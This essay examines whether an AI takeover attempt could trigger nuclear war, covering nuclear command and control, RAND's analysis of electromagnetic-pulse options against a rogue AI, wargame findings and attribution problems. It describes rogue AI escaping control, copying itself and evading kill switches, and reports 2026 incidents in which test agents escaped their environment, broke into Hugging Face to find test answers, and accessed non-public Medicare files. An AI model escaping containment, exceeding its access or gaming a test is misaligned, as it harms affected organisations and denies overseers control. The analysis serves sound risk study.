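# Could an attempted AI takeover set off a nuclear war?

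## What would nuclear escalation during an AI takeover attempt involve?

An AI takeover attempt is an effort by misaligned AI systems to seize decisive power from humans. A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour goes seriously against what its developers intended. No AI system has made such an attempt, and people disagree about whether one ever will. Those who take the possibility seriously often ask who would win. A narrower question is whether states could be led to fire nuclear weapons during the struggle, perhaps at each other, even if the AI did not want a nuclear war.

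A related term is rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control, whatever the cause. A misaligned system is not rogue while it runs on its developer's servers and an engineer can switch it off. Even a system with nothing wrong in its training can become rogue if, for example, a thief copies it, sets it running and loses track of it.

A failed takeover attempt could still be deadly. Failed human coups and uprisings have killed many people, and an AI that cut off power and water across several countries before engineers shut it down would also kill people.

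An AI takeover attempt could kill people in three ways. People may die in the struggle itself, as the AI attacks and governments hit back. The AI may win, and people may die from whatever it does next. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* covers this aftermath and predicts that large fractions of humanity would die, but that literal extinction is unlikely. Or the AI may deliberately start a nuclear war. The danger considered here is the first kind, in which nuclear war grows out of the struggle. An AI that runs on data centres and power stations would have an obvious reason to avoid a nuclear war, but the governments that have the weapons would be frightened and might use them.

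### Who holds the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. They had roughly 12,187 warheads in total at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
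| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same total. The two counts are not fully independent, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both. The figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to make because New START, the treaty that had supplied official American and Russian numbers, expired in February 2026, and France announced early that year that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

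In a crisis that unfolds in hours, the number of warheads ready to use matters more than the total. SIPRI estimates that 4,012 warheads are deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of the alert warheads are Russian or American, with smaller numbers belonging to France and Britain. Pakistan seems to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and India does so with nearly all of its own. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the vast majority of Chinese warheads are also stored separately, although China may now deploy up to 34 and is developing an early-warning system. The familiar scenario of a leader with minutes to decide therefore applies mainly to the United States and Russia, though China may be moving towards it.

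### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. According to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, it is made up of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

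The process starts with early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches with infrared sensors, and radars, which track missiles in flight. Before alerting the president that an attack is under way, the system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. This rule is meant to prevent a fault in one kind of sensor from being mistaken for an attack.

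If the warning seems real, the president joins an emergency conference in which the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders describe the possible attack and set out the options. An aide who is always near the president carries a satchel that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president picks one, proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and sends the order. Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, then carries it out. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service, in a companion brief on launch authority, thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

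A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Allowing for the time needed to detect and assess the attack and to launch a response, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide whether to launch.

The hurry comes from the option to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after a warning of incoming missiles and before they land. A government might do this because it fears that the first strike would destroy its land-based missiles or its means of commanding them. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may instead "ride out" an attack and respond later with the forces that survive, which would include submarines at sea. Waiting would give the government time to find out whether the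 attack was real, but the losses would be appalling if it was.

Critics of launch under attack say that the time pressure could lead to war by mistake, and they point to false warnings during the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack in the present security environment. That argument is reasonable in normal conditions, but it is weaker in a crisis where power grids are failing, nobody knows who is responsible and the generals already expect the worst. A takeover attempt might well produce such a crisis.

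Some nuclear decisions don't have to be made within minutes. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president could order a strike when no missiles are in the air. Using a nuclear weapon against a rogue AI would be this kind of decision. Officials might have days to debate it, but US law would not require the president to get anyone's approval.

Sources differ somewhat on how closely other states resemble the United States. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, finds that a single head of state appears to hold authority over nuclear use in practically every nuclear-armed country. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) describes more variation. India and Pakistan have councils to authorise nuclear use, and Pakistan's must reach consensus. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the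 general staff all have access to the codes, though outsiders do not know whether a launch needs all three. In China the power may lie with the Central Military Commission or with its chair alone.

Some of this disagreement comes from the difference between law and custom. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that in parliamentary states, including Britain and India, people expect a collective decision even if the prime minister could legally act alone. The sources still disagree about Russia, which the same article puts close to the American model. In a takeover attempt, a council could check one person's panic, but its members would need to reach each other, and an AI fighting for its survival might have disabled the telephones.

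Nuclear escalation would not require an AI to be involved in ordering a launch. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, under heavy secrecy, and they assume its role is mainly in supporting jobs such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. American warheads also have electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. The more plausible worry is that people with lawful authority to order a launch will do so based on bad information.

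### Kinds of escalation

Escalation here means the first use of nuclear weapons in a conflict, or an increase from a few nuclear explosions to many. It is deliberate when a government intentionally raises the level of violence and understands how the other side will see it. It is accidental when nobody in authority chose it, such as when a machine malfunctions or an officer fires without orders.

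Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee how its act will affect the other side. Suppose one state disables a rival's satellite to gain an edge in a conventional war, and the rival relies on that satellite to detect nuclear attack. The rival may take the attack on its satellite as a sign that a nuclear strike is coming. The Congressional Research Service notes that American defence officials have said an attack on their own nuclear command systems would be highly escalatory.

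A launch on a false warning does not fit these categories well. The leader orders the launch deliberately and knows what it will do, but he is answering an attack that never happened. Some writers would call it accidental war and others inadvertent war, so it is clearest to call it a launch on a false warning.

Catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two states set off by the actions of a third party. It can also be inadvertent, because the term refers only to who set off the war, not to how the two states came to their decisions. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023) gives the example of a state or terrorist group that makes an early-warning system show a nonexistent attack, hoping that the victim will retaliate against someone else. Unlike the third party in that example, a rogue AI could set off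 a catalytic war without wanting one.

### Three routes to nuclear use

A takeover attempt might end in nuclear use in three ways. First, governments could strike the AI, or the places and machines it controls, with nuclear weapons or in a way that alarms another nuclear state. Second, states could fail at attribution, which means identifying an attacker with enough confidence to act, and blame each other for the AI's attacks. Third, the disruption could produce a false warning of nuclear attack or make a real but harmless signal look like an attack.

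A hypothetical case shows how an AI takeover attempt could bring two countries close to nuclear war. Two nuclear-armed rivals, A and B, both depend heavily on computer networks. An AI built by a company in A escapes the company's control, and within days copies of it are running in a dozen countries. It disrupts power and communications in both A and B to stop engineers from shutting it down. B's investigators trace the attack to servers in A, and B's generals conclude that A's government ordered it and spend the week predicting war. A's government says it has lost control of the system, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. A then fires conventional missiles at a data centre that the AI has taken over in a third country, not far from B's border. B's satellites detect the launch, but B can't tell where the missiles are heading because its radar data travels over a network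 that the AI has brought down. B's leader has a few minutes to decide whether A is starting a war against B.

In the story, the AI never touches a nuclear weapon or tries to bring about a nuclear war. The escalation could also stop at several points. B might believe A. The two governments might treat the AI as a common enemy and warn each other before firing anything. B's leader might distrust a warning based on one kind of sensor, and wait.

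The evidence for different parts of this scenario varies widely in strength. Missile flight times and the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch are documented. The claim that governments would misjudge an AI's attack rests on an analogy with how they have misjudged human ones. We can only guess what a rogue AI could do to a power grid or a radar network, and whether it would try.

### What researchers have studied

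Very little of the literature deals with this problem directly. The closest work is a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which examines what a government could do about a rogue AI that has spread across the world's computers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The three options it considers are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. A HEMP is the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, and it can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Vermeer chose options that one state could in principle carry out quickly and alone, but acting that way might alarm the state's rivals.

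RAND also ran four exercises using the same scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend an American response (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

Beyond that there are some forum and blog posts, and a larger literature on AI and nuclear risk that mostly assumes AI under human control. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* is about war between states during a period of very fast AI progress. For example, a country that expects a rival to become unbeatable may prefer to attack while it still can. A footnote excludes nuclear war started deliberately by misaligned AI agents, on the grounds that the mechanisms are quite different and that misaligned AI gets plenty of attention elsewhere. Neither the essay's subject nor this exclusion covers a war that states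 stumble into while fighting an AI.

A more systematic sketch by Oliver Guest, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists four ways AI might make nuclear war more likely: AI could make it harder for a country to retaliate after a first strike; governments could delegate launch decisions to machines; hacking and faked media could leave leaders badly informed; or an incident with autonomous weapons could escalate. Guest guessed that together these make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 percent more likely, and he attributed roughly a fifth of the increase to bad information, the pathway most relevant here. He says the numbers are subjective, and they apply only if no transformative AI arrives. A successful takeover, or even a serious attempt, would probably need AI of about that power, so his estimate does not directly apply to a takeover scenario.

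Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways military uses of AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say that more advanced future systems are not their direct focus. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about rival states whose AI-enabled forces could encourage aggression. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) comes closer to the question of AI takeover. It describes three competing views of where AI is going, one of which includes loss of control, and says that an AI that escaped oversight could itself become the threat.

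The work on corrupted radar data applies well to a takeover attempt, because an operator faces much the same problem whether a hostile state or a rogue AI corrupted the data. Theories of deterrence apply badly, because they assume an opponent with cities to lose and a government to contact. A rogue AI may have neither, and the states fighting it would have a reason to cooperate that rivals in an ordinary war lack.

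## Would governments use nuclear weapons against an AI they could not control?

The most direct way a takeover attempt could lead to nuclear use is for a government to attack the AI with nuclear weapons. It could use the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) from a nuclear explosion to disable the electronics the AI depends on, or it could strike the buildings where the AI runs.

In his RAND paper, Vermeer considers the HEMP option for an extreme case, in which a globally distributed AI can act on the physical world as well as online and can keep going without human maintainers. If officials know where an AI is running and don't need a worldwide effect, he thinks they would probably do better with something narrower, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres.

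### How the pulse damages electronics

Vermeer takes most of his physics from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a technical report on the threat to the American power grid. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere gives off a flash of gamma rays. Those heading downward meet thicker air and, roughly 20 to 40 kilometres up, knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons in the same direction, creating an electric current that sends a powerful radio pulse to the ground, much as an antenna would. People below would feel no blast and receive no radiation.

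This fast pulse is called E1. It typically peaks within a few nanoseconds and ends in about a microsecond. A weaker phase, E2, follows and resembles the effects of lightning. Then comes E3, a slow pulse that can badly damage power grids. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it does the most harm to electronic devices.

E1 does its damage mainly through wires. Any piece of metal acts as an antenna, and a longer one picks up more voltage, so a device attached to a long cable is in more danger than an unconnected one. The standard assumption for the strongest E1 field is 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long and could be enough to destroy a small component.

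Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, so the same centimetre of metal indoors would pick up about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are among the better-shielded buildings. If he is right, the pulse would be weaker inside the buildings where an attacker most needed it to work.

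The direct evidence of what a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse does to electrical equipment comes from a few nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* recounts that one American test, Starfish Prime, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. The Soviet tests took place over land and damaged long communication and power lines, diesel generators and radar systems. The equipment of that time was bulky and hardy, and Savage and colleagues expect modern electronics to fare worse. But they reject the idea that a pulse would send a country back to the Stone Age, and they doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop. More recent experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute, cited by Vermeer, found that buildings and surge protectors can limit the damage even in strong fields. Vermeer concludes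 that nobody could know what a pulse would do to an AI's hardware without setting one off.

### How many explosions it would take

The electromagnetic pulse from a single nuclear explosion can reach most of a continent, but only weakly. It travels in straight lines to every point on the ground within line of sight of the burst. From a height of 500 kilometres, it would reach places about 2,400 kilometres away. But the field on the ground is strongest when the burst is below 100 kilometres. In an example from Savage and colleagues, the best height is about 75 kilometres, and even then the average field across the exposed area is only 10.4 percent of the peak.

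A bigger bomb would not solve the problem. Gamma rays carry only about 0.1 percent of the energy of a typical high-altitude explosion, and the peak field depends much more on details of the weapon's design than on its total power.

Vermeer estimates that one burst would produce a strong field, meaning more than 75 percent of the peak, over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The horizon from an altitude of 75 kilometres encloses about 3 million square kilometres, so a burst at that height would produce a strong field over only about a thirtieth of the area its pulse reaches. Dividing a larger area by 100,000 square kilometres gives the number of bursts needed to cover it with a strong field.

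| Area to cover | Size (million sq km) | Bursts needed | Share of the US stockpile of 3,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 8 | 80 | 2% |
| A tenth of the Earth's land | 15 | 150 | 4% |
| All of the Earth's land | 150 | 1,500 | 41% |

Vermeer gives 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States and 150 for a tenth of the world's land. The last row extends his arithmetic. All these numbers are rough, because he read the size of the strong patch off a diagram for one sample weapon. They are also probably too low for complete coverage, since rounded patches have to overlap to leave no gaps.

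The United States and Russia clearly have enough warheads for the smaller campaigns. 150 warheads would be about a quarter of China's stockpile and two-thirds of Britain's. But each country could do less than its warhead count suggests, because the weapons would need suitable designs and missiles that could deliver them to the right points in the sky, and a government would want to keep many in reserve to deter its rivals.

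The attacker would also have to leave gaps between bursts, because each explosion ionises the atmosphere and interferes with the pulse from the next one. Nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. A large HEMP attack might come in waves, and the AI could use the pauses to move or repair itself. Meanwhile, other governments would be watching a nuclear bombardment without knowing when it would end.

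### When a HEMP attack would make sense

Vermeer thinks four things would have to be true. The pulse would have to disable enough of the electronics the AI depends on. The attacker would need enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to do more harm to the AI than to people's ability to survive and fight it. And other nuclear states would have to not retaliate on a massive scale.

Of these conditions, having enough weapons is the easiest for the United States to meet, at least for a limited set of targets. No one knows whether the pulse would disable enough electronics, and probably no one would know until the attack was over.

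It is hard to judge whether an electromagnetic pulse would do more harm to an AI or to people. An AI needs electricity, so a pulse that brought down the grid could hurt it even if its chips survived. But people need electricity for water, food distribution and hospitals, and they would need computers and communications to hunt down whatever was left of the AI. The AI might have shielded robots, or a stored copy that it could restore later. Vermeer says that if it could recover in this way, crippling human infrastructure would be extremely counterproductive.

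The greatest danger in using nuclear weapons against an AI is how other nuclear states would react. To reach an AI that had spread around the world, the United States would have to use nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer writes that unless it had first convinced those countries of its intentions, the attack would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". He thinks this would invite a nuclear response from adversaries, and even from partners.

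Russia's early-warning system would show missiles rising from American silos or submarines and warheads coming towards Russia. Russia could not tell from their flight path that the warheads were set to explode at 75 kilometres, because a warhead on its way to a city or a missile silo passes through that height less than a minute before it lands. The Russian president would have to decide whether to launch under attack before he could find out whether the warheads would explode at that height or continue to the ground. Even the first explosions might not reassure him, since the electromagnetic pulse could damage the radars and communications he needed to see what was coming next, and a state planning a real first strike might well want to begin by doing that damage.

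The attack could also leave a rival with a motive and the means to retaliate. Savage and colleagues report that the American military has long taken E1 seriously and has hardened and tested its systems, while the civilian side has largely neglected it. If Russia and China have made similar choices, a HEMP would black out their cities but leave many of their missiles working.

The United States could try to explain itself first, and a rival that was also under attack from the AI would have some reason to listen. But a state planning a first strike could offer the same explanation. A plan that depends on consent is also odd, because governments that trusted each other enough to allow nuclear explosions over their own territory would surely trust each other enough to shut down their own data centres, which would do much less damage.

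The United States could limit the bursts to the sky above its own land. Rivals would still see launches and nuclear explosions, but no warheads would be heading towards them, so the risk of retaliation would be lower. The bursts would ruin the American grid, though, and most copies of the AI in other countries would keep running.

Vermeer concludes that the collateral damage and the risk of nuclear escalation probably make HEMP "a highly unattractive option except in the most extreme circumstances". He adds that all four conditions may be extremely unlikely to hold at once, especially for an attack with worldwide effects. His reasoning about retaliation seems sound. It depends on how nuclear states watch for attack, not on guesses about what AI will be able to do, which is much less well understood.

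### What governments might try first

Leaders would be more tempted by a nuclear option if everything else had failed, and the alternatives that Vermeer examines are weak.

One option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could no longer spread or coordinate its copies. The United States might start with the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the system's root servers, and nine are based in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI might bypass the system by using numerical addresses directly.

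Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks hitting the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Even after a successful shutdown, the AI would still be running on the machines it already occupied, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

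Governments might also try to fight the AI with software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a hunter-killer AI that would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He considers these tools relatively more likely to work than a HEMP or an internet shutdown, but they are highly speculative. A hunter-killer AI independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to restrain AI.

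AI companies are already building kill switches, but researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill backed by members of both parties in the US Congress, would force companies to build such switches into their systems. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill and treats the scenarios behind it as science fiction. A working switch could keep leaders from having to consider nuclear weapons at all, but it would be much less useful after the AI had copied itself to machines that its developer did not control.

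Vermeer suggests that governments could combine these measures, first attacking the AI with software tools, then shutting down the internet to try to slow its spread, and using a HEMP only as a last resort. But a government that followed this order would have to explain its nuclear launches to rivals after helping to disable much of the world's communications.

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) concludes in his newsletter, *Import AI 436*, that humanity could, at least for now, expect to lose such a fight. Vermeer told Vox that "we have only bad options left to us" if a hostile AI has already spread around the world, although he considers an extinction-level AI catastrophe unlikely. The weakness of the HEMP option gives a calm government a reason not to use it, but a government that believes it is about to lose everything may try things that probably won't work.

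### Strikes on data centres

A government that knew where an AI was running could attack the building. Vermeer set physical strikes aside because they would be difficult to carry out globally. The best-known discussion of such strikes is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. That discussion is mainly about rivalry between states.

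Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others by building a vastly superior AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. They have reason to do so because the state could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI could threaten everyone if it does not. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major AI powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is fairly easy and large data centres are hard to protect.

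They set out an example of an escalation ladder, on which each step is more violent or more visible than the one before.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
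| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

This ladder does not include nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues think even conventional strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary. But they say that in dire circumstances states might climb "existing escalation ladders", and between nuclear powers the last step on those ladders is nuclear war.

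Several of their recommendations aim to keep a conflict from getting that far. States should make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a limited attack. They should improve their ability to sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, so that they don't need missiles. They should accept inspections that help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary consumer services. And they should build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a major city.

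Building data centres in remote areas, as advised, would save lives if a strike happened. It might also make a strike more likely, because a leader who would never bomb a city might be willing to bomb a building in the desert. Missile silos may be in remote areas too, and some data centres could end up near them. A missile aimed at one of those data centres could then look like an attack on a state's nuclear forces.

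The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a deeper weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, based on what its spies tell it about a rival's AI progress. It could easily strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend espionage and inspections to provide better information, but neither is likely to produce certainty in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller instead want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

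MAIM is also designed to work before anyone loses control, by using the threat of sabotage to deter a government from pursuing a reckless project. After an AI has escaped, that government may be as frightened as everyone else, and threatening it won't bring the AI back. A strike at that point would be an attempt to limit the damage. If states went to war over a project still under human control, the war would result from competition over AI, and it would be wrong to count its victims as deaths from a takeover attempt.

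### Strikes on another nuclear state's soil

The danger of a strike on an escaped AI depends heavily on where the data centre is. A government could send engineers or police to shut down a data centre in its own country, and could ask a friendly country to do the same. The hard case is a data centre in a nuclear-armed rival that can't shut the AI down, refuses to, or denies that there is a problem.

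Even there, an attacker would have little reason to use a nuclear warhead. A conventional missile could disable a data centre, which is an ordinary building full of delicate equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A nuclear weapon would add fallout, many more deaths and a much stronger reason to retaliate.

An underground data centre might be different, since conventional weapons could fail to reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one for a leading AI project would take three to five times as long as building a standard data centre, and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. There may therefore be few such targets.

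Conventional missiles do not remove the nuclear danger, however. The country under attack may be unable to tell what kind of warhead a missile is carrying until it lands, or whether the attacker is aiming at one building or starting a larger campaign. A government that had firmly decided against using nuclear weapons could therefore still provoke a nuclear response. This seems a more plausible route to nuclear war than a deliberate nuclear attack on the AI, because leaders could much more easily persuade themselves to launch a limited conventional strike.

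In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called for an international ban on large AI training runs, backed by a willingness to launch air strikes on data centres that violated it. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent these training runs. He meant the risk that enforcing the ban might lead to nuclear war, and was not proposing nuclear strikes on data centres.

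His argument depends on his belief that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. If that is true, even a nuclear war is the smaller disaster, because some people would survive it. Risking nuclear war to stop AI looks much worse to somebody who thinks that a takeover is improbable or, like Redwood Research, that it would probably not kill everyone. Yudkowsky was also writing about preventing such an AI from being trained. Bombing a data centre could achieve that, but bombing it after the AI has left would bring the same risk of war for much less benefit.

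### Does a widely copied AI offer a target?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an escaped AI might copy itself to scattered data centres and pay for its operations with stolen money. They warn that people may never regain control once a single powerful system escapes. Destroying one building would eliminate only one of many copies. Nuclear weapons would have few uses against such a system. A government that knew where the copies were could cut the power, send in troops or fire conventional missiles. If it didn't know, it would have no specific targets and would be left with options such as detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The pulse's effect on shielded computers is highly uncertain.

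One reason to doubt that this settles the matter is that storing an AI is much easier than running it. Many ordinary machines could store the files, but running a powerful system at speed takes specialised chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most of the world's AI computing power is concentrated in large data centres. Destroying those could slow an AI down considerably, even if some copies survived. Vermeer assumes that the United States could find enough weapons for a HEMP attack on a limited set of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But governments could switch off the data centres on their own territory without using weapons. The remaining data centres would be in states that refused to cooperate, and an attack would be most dangerous if those states had nuclear weapons.

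Governments might also consider nuclear weapons if an AI acquired a physical base, with factories, robots and perhaps a buried computing site. Vermeer says that a HEMP might have a place as a last resort, especially against a rogue AI with a robust physical presence. The best case for using a nuclear weapon against an AI would be a heavily defended base that conventional weapons could not destroy. This case is also the most speculative, since it assumes that an AI could build such a base without people stopping it. An AI capable of that would probably keep copies elsewhere, and it might have human allies who legally owned the site and a government willing to defend it.

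A strike of any kind would be most useful in the first hours or days, while the AI was still in one or two places. But officials would then have the least evidence that it was dangerous and the weakest justification for firing missiles into another country. By the time the threat was obvious enough for a president to consider a nuclear weapon, the AI might have spread too widely for the weapon to do much good.

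## Could states blame each other for an attack made by an AI?

Until a government knows that an AI is behind an attack, it can't decide whether to cut the AI's power, bomb its data centre or leave it alone. In the first days of a takeover attempt, officials might know only that power stations were failing and people were dying. Hackers working for rival states have broken into power grids and government networks for years, so a rival would be the obvious suspect. If the victim retaliated against a country that had done nothing, it could start a catalytic war, which is a war between two states set off by a third party.

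### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND's four exercises come closest to testing this problem directly. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, over two months starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the president's senior advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

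Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody can say who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

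All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about who had carried out the attack and whether China was involved. If it was China, players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, players wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

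The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close help with its computer networks. A wrong guess would also be hard to reverse, because after a week of American mobilisation, Chinese leaders would have good reason to suspect a trick if Washington announced that the real enemy was an AI.

Two other findings suggest how a wrong guess might become dangerous. Players who feared further attacks tended to favour more aggressive responses, and in the first days of a takeover attempt everybody would fear further attacks. The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter it. Deterrence usually means moving forces or raising their alert level. China might be under attack from the same agents and wondering whether the United States had sent them.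 It could then mistake American military movements for the second stage of the attack.

The players thought some steps made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would buy time without accusing anyone.

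Smith and colleagues do not mention any discussion of using nuclear weapons. The closest they report is from the second turn, when players brainstormed ways to counterattack the AI, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Such weapons can be nuclear or non-nuclear, and they do not say which kind the players meant. It is mildly reassuring that people playing senior officials could hear of an act of war on American soil and apparently not turn to nuclear weapons, but they had only two hours and much else to discuss.

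The exercises also left out the part of the crisis in which escalation would happen. Everyone played an American, so no Chinese team had to interpret American threats and decide whether to answer them. The script revealed the truth after a week, so the exercises didn't test what would happen if the United States acted against China and was wrong about who was responsible, or if the evidence stayed ambiguous for a month. Four small groups are too few to estimate how often real officials would blame China, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response. The exercises are better evidence that officials' response would depend on whom they blamed than that they would blame the wrong party.

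### How long attribution took in 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents give some idea of how quickly people can work out whose agents carried out an attack. None of them was a takeover attempt. As far as anyone has established, the agents were trying to complete tasks their developers had given them.

The most serious case involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents were looking for the answers to the test.

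Hugging Face quickly worked out what kind of attacker it faced. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had used its own AI tools to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and had already told the police. But it did not know which model had powered the agents. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but neither was correct.

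OpenAI was no better informed. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm went off about strange activity inside OpenAI's own network, but at first nobody connected it to the breach. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as responsible on 21 July.

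The developer took a week after the intrusion ended to realise that the agents were its own. The RAND scenario gave investigators the same amount of time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier clues.

Attribution took far longer in Australia. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The government did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents presented to parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, but it emailed an address for cybersecurity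 tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours.

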